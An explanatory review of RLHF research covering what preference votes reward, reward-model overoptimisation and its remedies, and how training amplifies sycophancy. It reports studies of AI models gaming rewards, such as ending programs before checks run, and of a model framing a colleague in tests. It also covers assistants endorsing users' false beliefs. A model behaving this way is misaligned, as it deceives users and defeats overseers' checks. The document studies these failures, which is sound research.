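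Highly capable models differed widely in safety on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the later GPT-5.1 each scored 2.60 out of 3 for helpfulness, but GPT-4.1 scored 1.77 for safety and GPT-5.1 scored 2.51. These scores don't show whether raters' votes caused the difference, because developers now also train agents with several other signals.

Some of those signals make behaviour worse. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training models by imitation on apparently harmless agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that rewarding a model for correct answers found by searching gradually undid the safety of its searches. Adding a penalty for moving towards harmful searches restored that safety within 200 training steps. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026),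 models trained on tasks where breaking a rule raised the reward often learned to break it, even when such tasks were a minority, and kept doing so on new tasks. The effects of training with feedback on the rules also carried over to new tasks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models could earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the checks ran. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One version of Olmo 3 had a misalignment rate of 65% on a test that gave it a chance to frame a colleague, but only 3% and 6% on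 two sets of questions, so a developer who tested it only with questions would have missed most of the problem.

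## What do people reward when they vote?

Raters' criteria shape what a reward model learns, but a vote records only which answer the rater preferred. Researchers can infer some of those criteria by looking for traits that winning answers share across thousands of pairs.

They could start from a list of suspected traits, such as length or flattery, but then they would find only what someone had thought to look for. A method that Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's in My Human Feedback?* needs no such list. It has three steps:

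1. **Represent the difference between two answers.** An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the result with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis when the other doesn't.
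2. **Put the features into words.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers. A smaller model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the two don't match. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survived.
3. **Measure how each feature shifts the vote.** The researchers fit the formula P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is how many more words it has. The function σ is the one in the Bradley-Terry model, and β is the effect of the feature when length is held constant.

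The first two steps show what a dataset can measure, without using the votes. If both answers to every prompt are equally secular, no number of votes can show whether raters prefer secular answers to traditional ones.

### Seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's votes from 2022, and Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a website. PRISM (not the 2026 paper of that name) and Community Alignment contain conversations about values. PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture are collections for training open models. The Reddit dataset uses upvotes on comments instead of votes between two answers.

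The table gives some of the larger effects in percentage points. An effect of −31 for refusing means that, at equal length, an answer wins roughly a third of the time if only it refuses and roughly two thirds of the time if only its rival refuses.

| Dataset | Effects on an answer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type +19; refusing the request −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions +36; prose instead of lists −48 |
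| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement +44; declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic −14 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice +31; anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance +10 |
| HH-RLHF | Helping with a violent or illegal request −14; uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilling a harmful request −34; a brief reply without explanation −28 |
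| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language +43; a short, minimal answer −34 |

People prefer direct answers in almost every dataset, but many other preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Researchers had an AI model label the same traits in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment. Developers often merge such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture has to average contradictory preferences.

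These effects are correlations, and the trait may not be what the rater cared about. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The annotators were probably rejecting an irrelevant answer, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers about climate policy.

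Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results mostly concern taste. The readable features accounted for 93% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. They therefore miss most of what Anthropic's annotators responded to in HH-RLHF.

### Chatbot Arena and the vote against refusing

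Chatbot Arena is a public website for ranking language models. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or calls a tie. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess and give more points for beating a strong opponent. Voters have an advantage over annotators because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. But they are anonymous, they don't follow a developer's guidelines, and many come to test the models' limits.

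Zeng, Wang and colleagues found a sign of this in *EvalTree* (2025) while looking for the weaknesses of strong models. They sorted the site's prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills and ranked 64 models on each branch. On a branch about ethical communication in sensitive contexts, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The branch contained many toxic requests, which the small models fulfilled and the stronger ones refused. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the branch's prompts as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the site.

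The researchers then looked at every pair in which the tool flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters preferred the flagged answer 50.89% of the time and the other about 28% of the time; the rest were ties. On the ethical communication branch, the flagged answer won 86.84% of the votes and the other less than 3%.

The non-toxic answer was often a refusal, so many voters were choosing between the text they had asked for and no text at all. Their votes therefore don't show that half of all visitors like toxicity. Some of the requests were more tasteless than dangerous. In one pair that Movva and colleagues print, a user wanted a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor whose companions had mysteriously disappeared. One model wrote it, and the other replied that it didn't feel comfortable doing so.

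Dislike of refusals is only part of the explanation, because some voters evidently wanted the sexual content itself. Answers that avoided sexual content lost 14 points on Chatbot Arena, and the effect did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

A small number of these votes can make a reward model much less safe. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena's votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the 1,000 votes in which the anti-refusal feature was strongest, and a new reward model scored 46.2% without getting noticeably worse at anything else. Reversing the same votes also changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points, including a 112-point gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing votes replaces visitors' choices with the ones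 the researchers thought they should have made, which is defensible for training a safe assistant, but the result no longer measures public preference.

### Recruited annotators and conversations about values

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares Chatbot Arena with two other datasets. MultiPref has votes from expert and non-expert annotators on the same answers, and PRISM's participants discussed controversial subjects such as abortion and religion. For each of 40 traits, an AI model judged which answer in a pair showed more of the trait, and the researchers measured how often the human vote agreed. The table converts their agreement scores into the share of votes won by the answer with more of the trait, leaving out ties and pairs that didn't differ on it.

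| The answer that... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 75% | 62% | 73% |
| is longer | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| is more polite | 71% | 51% | 63% |
| includes more ethical considerations | 66% | 49% | 64% |
| refuses to answer | 59% | 13% | 34% |
| is more offensive | 15% | 87% | 29% |

Chatbot Arena voters, MultiPref annotators and PRISM participants all favour structure and length. The MultiPref and PRISM groups also reward politeness and ethical considerations, which make almost no difference on Chatbot Arena. Preferences reverse most sharply on offensiveness, but that result rests on few votes, since only 70 of the 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs differed on it.

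PRISM's participants disliked refusals but didn't want the model to take sides. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, a neutral, non-partisan tone gained 9 points, while stating a definite opinion lost 8 and declining to give any view lost 14. People who raise abortion with a chatbot seem to want a substantive answer that covers more than one side.

The two methods give different results for informality. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, but Findeis and colleagues found only weak preferences there for both casual and formal language. Movva and colleagues counted jokes, exclamations and emojis as part of that tone, and they also held length constant. Small differences in how researchers define a trait can evidently change the result, so the large reversals are more trustworthy than the modest ones.

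### How strong is the preference for length and formatting?

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, call the bias towards length modest, although the table suggests that longer answers have a clear advantage. Across about 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, they found that the winning answer was only 2.87 words longer on average. Giving a reward model each answer's length improved its predictions less than giving it each answer's toxicity.

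These findings are compatible because the average gap in words depends on both what voters prefer and how much the answers differ in length. Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the time. If the two answers always differ by 10 words, the winner will be 3 words longer on average. If they always differ by 100 words, it will be 30 words longer, even though the preference is equally strong. In HH-RLHF, most pairs were close in length, so even a strong preference for longer answers would produce only a small average gap.

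The datasets differ too. HH-RLHF combines votes on helpfulness with votes on harm, so a short refusal can beat a long, dangerous plan. Its answers come from Anthropic's early models, and none of the 24 readable features that Movva and colleagues found in the dataset concerns headings or lists. In Community Alignment, by contrast, the use of prose instead of lists had the largest effect of any feature. HH-RLHF's answers gave annotators little chance to express a preference about formatting, so studying that dataset alone could make formatting seem unimportant.

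People can have good reasons to prefer longer, well-structured answers. One Community Alignment annotator chose a list of stops for a cycling trip because it made the route easier to understand. Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured answers that the AI judge considered more accurate and that gave more examples, both of which take space. But an estimated 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists. A preference for length and structure becomes a problem when a model can win votes by adding words and bold type without adding anything useful.

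In April 2025, Chatbot Arena tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta released. Findeis and colleagues gave the released version the same prompts and found that the experimental version's answers were longer, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted in nearly every case. The site's voters reward both length and formatting, though the comparison doesn't show why Meta built the experimental version that way.

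### Reactions in ordinary conversations

Most people who use a chatbot never compare two answers, but they do react to the one they get. They say "great job", point out an error or rephrase the question. Developers could collect huge numbers of these reactions at almost no cost, and they would come from people with real tasks to finish.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these reactions in conversations from Chatbot Arena's site and from WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. Users often complained or corrected the model, especially later in a conversation, but rarely praised it. Praise was a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. On Chatbot Arena's site, some of the praise was part of an attempt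 to get the model to do harmful tasks.

Even recognising users' reactions is hard. GPT-4o mini was right only 55% of the time when it sorted users' messages in fully labelled conversations into praise, complaint and neither.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. After training on reactions from Chatbot Arena's site, Vicuna still scored 6.09 out of 10 on the short questions of MT-Bench, but its score on the harder WildBench fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved on both tests, though only slightly on WildBench.

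A complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down because it often explains what was wrong. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini rewrite the faulty WildChat answers, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the models to imitate the rewrites. Using the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason is that WildBench's prompts already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the prompts less closely.

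### Instructions, prompts and voters

MultiPref is the best test of how much the choice of voters matters, because different people judged the same answers. Findeis and colleagues scored each group's preference for length on a scale where 0 means no relation to the vote and 1 means the longer answer always wins. Two sets of expert votes scored 0.30 and 0.32, both sets of non-expert votes scored 0.37, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.38. The groups favoured much the same traits, so expertise changed the strength of the preferences more than their direction. This comparison doesn't cover differences between social groups.

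Instructions can reverse a preference, as Anthropic's separate votes on helpfulness and harm showed, although the prompts for those two sets also differed. Votes also depend on the answers on offer. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets capture different preferences. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so its annotators voted on matters such as whether to favor luxury or thrift.

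On Chatbot Arena, the person who asks for something offensive also judges the answers, so researchers can't fully separate the effect of the prompts from that of the voters. The site's votes on refusals are good evidence of what those visitors wanted from those requests, but not of what the public wants a chatbot to refuse.

A developer can check some of this before paying for any votes, because the first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method need only the answers. Those steps can show, for example, that annotators of a planned dataset would never have to choose between a confident guess and an admission of doubt.

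## What does the reward model get wrong, and what happens when it is pushed hard?

A reward model can predict most of annotators' choices and still badly overrate a few answers. This does little harm until a developer trains a policy to produce the highest-scoring answers. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training for high scores favors both kinds. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The errors here are failures to predict what annotators would choose, as distinct from mistakes the annotators make themselves.

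In the mildest case, the errors are random. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, we should expect an answer that scores 4 points above average to be only 2 points better than average, with error accounting for the other 2. Choosing the higher-scoring answer still helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest.

The damage is worse when training leads to answers unlike any the annotators judged. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues saw trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

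The moon-landing example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are long, padded lectures, and 29% rather than 30% are off topic. Annotators would rate the lectures 0, but they never saw one, and the reward model scores them 3. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

| | Start | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
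| Share of padded lectures | 1% | 3% | 6% | 21% | 72% | 99.9% |
| Average predicted score | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.99 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| Average true score | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

At first the true score rises, because training favours the simple answer as well as the lectures. Then the lectures displace the simple answer and the true score collapses, though a developer who watched only the predicted score would see steady improvement throughout. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

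### Two halves of the same data

To find the true score, a developer has to ask people again, which is slow and expensive. As a cheaper check, Bai and colleagues split Anthropic's comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. A real improvement should raise both scores, while a gain that depends on one model's quirks should raise only that model's score.

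The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 samples of reinforcement learning, then diverged, with the model used for training giving the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of annotators, so the two models could share errors that this test would miss. When annotators compared versions of a later policy, they judged that it had improved a lot during training, but their votes did not match the reward model's predictions.

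Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to choose either of two answers. Shifting to a 55–45 split gives a divergence of 0.005, and shifting to 60–40 gives 0.020. The second shift raises the average reward twice as much as the first, but its divergence is four times as large. The same relationship holds for any small change to a policy not yet optimised for the reward. Bai and colleagues inferred that most of their training consisted of such small changes, and speculated that the linear range might be where RLHF selects among existing behaviours instead of teaching new ones.

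*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible gain in reward is exactly β times the sum of two divergences, one from the new policy to the old and the other from the old to the new. In the original moon-landing example at β = 1, these are 0.232 and 0.243, and their sum of 0.475 equals the rise in average reward. The square-root rule is exact only when rewards follow a bell curve.

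### A model in place of the people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human judges with a model, which made the true score easy to measure. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and used it to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold model could score the policy's answers at every stage.

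The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score's change from the start:

Best-of-N: R = d (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how much optimisation helps, and b how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL penalty.) For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

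Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-N does for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Best-of-N has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only about 10 even at N = 60,000. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

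Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

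This experiment isolates the proxies' errors in copying the judge, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxies may resemble the gold model more than they would resemble people. If so, overoptimisation could be worse when the proxies are trained on real people's votes.

### How far a given number of votes can go

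Gao and colleagues found no equally neat formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They treat training as picking the best of many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of n such answers is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. A policy that moves further than log M therefore has no more information to guide it, and risks overoptimisation.

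They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free comparisons, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%. The two fit almost equally well there, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Either way, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

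Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model. They have not yet tested it with human votes or by training a policy. Their work supports Gao and colleagues' main finding, and they add that the safe amount of optimisation depends on how many votes the reward model learned from.

### Leanings that come from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on rather than from the votes. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for these preferences in ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

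The same developer trained two reward models on the same votes, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. In an earlier comparison, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The new study found the same pattern across 54 versions of the question. Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends", while Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success". The underlying language models already had these leanings before instruction training.

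Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same votes and settings for both. The gap in values narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Gemma and Llama ones after 100,000. Another pair of reward models had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

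Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, but annotators' votes can't explain why one reward model prefers "Love" and another "Freedom". The models probably differ because few comparisons in ordinary datasets depend on such a choice, so training leaves their original leanings in place. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the study doesn't show how much these leanings change a trained assistant's behaviour.

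### Do benchmark scores predict a good policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a set of prompts and answers where the better answers are already known. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one called *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. They then tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection, using each to pick the best of 16 answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, so they are a good guide to how well a reward model works for best-of-N.

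Reward models' benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well they worked in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Among those built from the same model family as the policy, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, including some with top benchmark scores. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy's.

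*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two models scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, with 74.1% and 74.7% on one of them. But a policy trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose.

The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often chose correctly for bad reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge picks the kinder, better answer because it uses bullet points. A benchmark counts that choice as correct, but training on it could fill a policy's answers with bullet points. On the benchmark with those scores, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both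 wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the exact percentages depend on one model's standard for a good reason. But when Lai and colleagues trained reward models to match the reasons as well as the choices, the resulting policies improved.

The reward model's size may matter for similar reasons. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. Reward models with higher benchmark scores didn't necessarily produce better policies there either.

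This fits with how the two methods use a reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers stays close to what the starting model would write, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers far from those in any benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark, which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks do.

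### A stronger KL penalty

Raising β is the simplest remedy, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why it can help. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the best policy makes that answer e^(1/β) times too common relative to accurately scored ones. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

However, a penalty discourages moves towards better answers as well as moves towards overrated ones. Gao and colleagues found that, whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so increasing the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. The penalty can't remove inherited leanings either, since it pulls the policy back towards a language model that has leanings of its own.

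Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can also fail if extreme errors are common enough. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a nonsense answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Raising that chance to 1% adds 10 points to the average score but only about 0.15 to the KL divergence, so the penalty barely increases. The other 99% of answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of current reward models seem mild enough for the penalty to work, but warned that those of future reward signals might not be.

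### Several reward models together

Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. If only one of five models overrates the padded lectures by 3 points, the average overrates them by 0.6. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that these ensembles reduced overoptimisation. The ensembles worked better when their models differed from the start of pretraining than when only their fine-tuning differed.

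Averaging doesn't help with an error that all the models share. If all five score the lectures 3, the average is also 3. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that enlarging the ensemble leads to the policy that maximizes the models' average reward, including any bias in it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that shared errors in scoring particular answers can still be exploited after averaging. Ensembles are therefore least useful when they are built the cheapest way, with every member starting from the same language model and learning from the same votes.

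### Fresh votes on the newest policy

Collecting new comparisons addresses the cause more directly, because annotators judge the answers the policy has started to write. Anthropic did this roughly every week in 2022. To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from early, improved and newest models. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. But votes on better answers were harder to predict, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on the early comparisons to 67% on the newest.

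*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of RLHF on very small models, with a larger model replacing the human raters. After one round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even when the policy had moved far from the starting model. The best approach was to train each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restart the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation.

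Most of the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The coefficient a in their formula stays the same, so new rounds don't reduce the loss from random error.

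New comparisons can correct the reward model only where annotators notice what is wrong with the responses it favours. They would soon mark down padded lectures, but not a mistake that most of them miss, such as a wrong tax deadline.

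## Why does training on approval produce flattery and convincing errors?

A reward model that predicted every vote perfectly would still reproduce the raters' mistakes. Raters may pick an answer because it agrees with the person asking, or because it makes a false claim sound convincing.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Assistants trained on human feedback often agree too readily. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along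 with the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To test whether human votes encourage flattery, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a formula that predicts the vote from the traits. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new votes, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single trait changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also helped, so the annotators were not simply choosing flattery over truth.

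Truth and agreement conflict most directly when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and generated answers that endorsed each one as persuasively as possible, choosing the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred an answer that corrected the user and explained why, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 chose the persuasive endorsement over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually chose the correction when an explanation was included, but still picked the endorsement 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The crowd-workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so the corrections could not hurt their pride.

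Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user's claim is unsound. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI model to judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The table shows the share of pairs won by the more agreeable answer minus the share won by the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

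| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| About the user's own actions or work, and valid | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Moral and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was wrong. Personal advice may also be a problem. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for such advice in three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers contained more emotional validation but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

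Even a weak preference for agreeable answers can be harmful. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF and on Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these votes, but the formula for the best policy indicates how a preference of that size could affect a trained model.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

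Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model endorse false beliefs more often. They start from the formula for the best policy, which weights each answer by exp(r/β). (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.) Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For any prompt,

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

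where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than the others. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, agreement goes with high exponentiated reward.

If the starting model agrees with probability p, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among the rest.

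Suppose a user believes that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. The starting model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an agreeing answer then scores log 1.5, or about 0.41 points, more than a correction. When the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, agreeing answers get a weight of m₁ = 1.5 and corrections get m₀ = 1, so the average weight under the starting model is Z = 1.15. The covariance between agreement and weight is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105. Dividing this by Z gives a rise of 0.09, which takes agreement from 30% to 39%. When β is 0.1, m₁ becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and agreement reaches 96%.

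Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes if the starting model is sure of its facts, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Strong optimisation weakens this protection. A model that initially agrees 1% of the time would agree 1.5% at β = 1, but 37% at β = 0.1.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. This test can fail under stronger optimisation, because exponentiating gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, and the tenth is persuasive enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, so the mean reward gap favours corrections. The table shows how often the model would agree in each case.

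| Scores | Start | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreeing answers score slightly higher | 30% | 34% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| Most agreeing answers score lower, but a few score very high | 30% | 26% | 31% | 71% | over 99% |

If only a few agreeing answers are persuasive, a developer who trains lightly will see sycophancy fall and may conclude that the votes discourage it. With further training, the model learns to give the persuasive ones.

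Raters can create a gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers only through votes on pairs that contain one of each. The sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds of those votes, so agreement can win most votes and still receive a lower average reward. If agreement wins 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and loses 99 to 1 in the tenth, it gets 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds is −0.09. Raters can therefore offset a lot of mild favouritism towards agreement by decisively rejecting the worst flattery. This assumes unlimited votes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the votes don't fit it, the conclusion holds only when raters' bias is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

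Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

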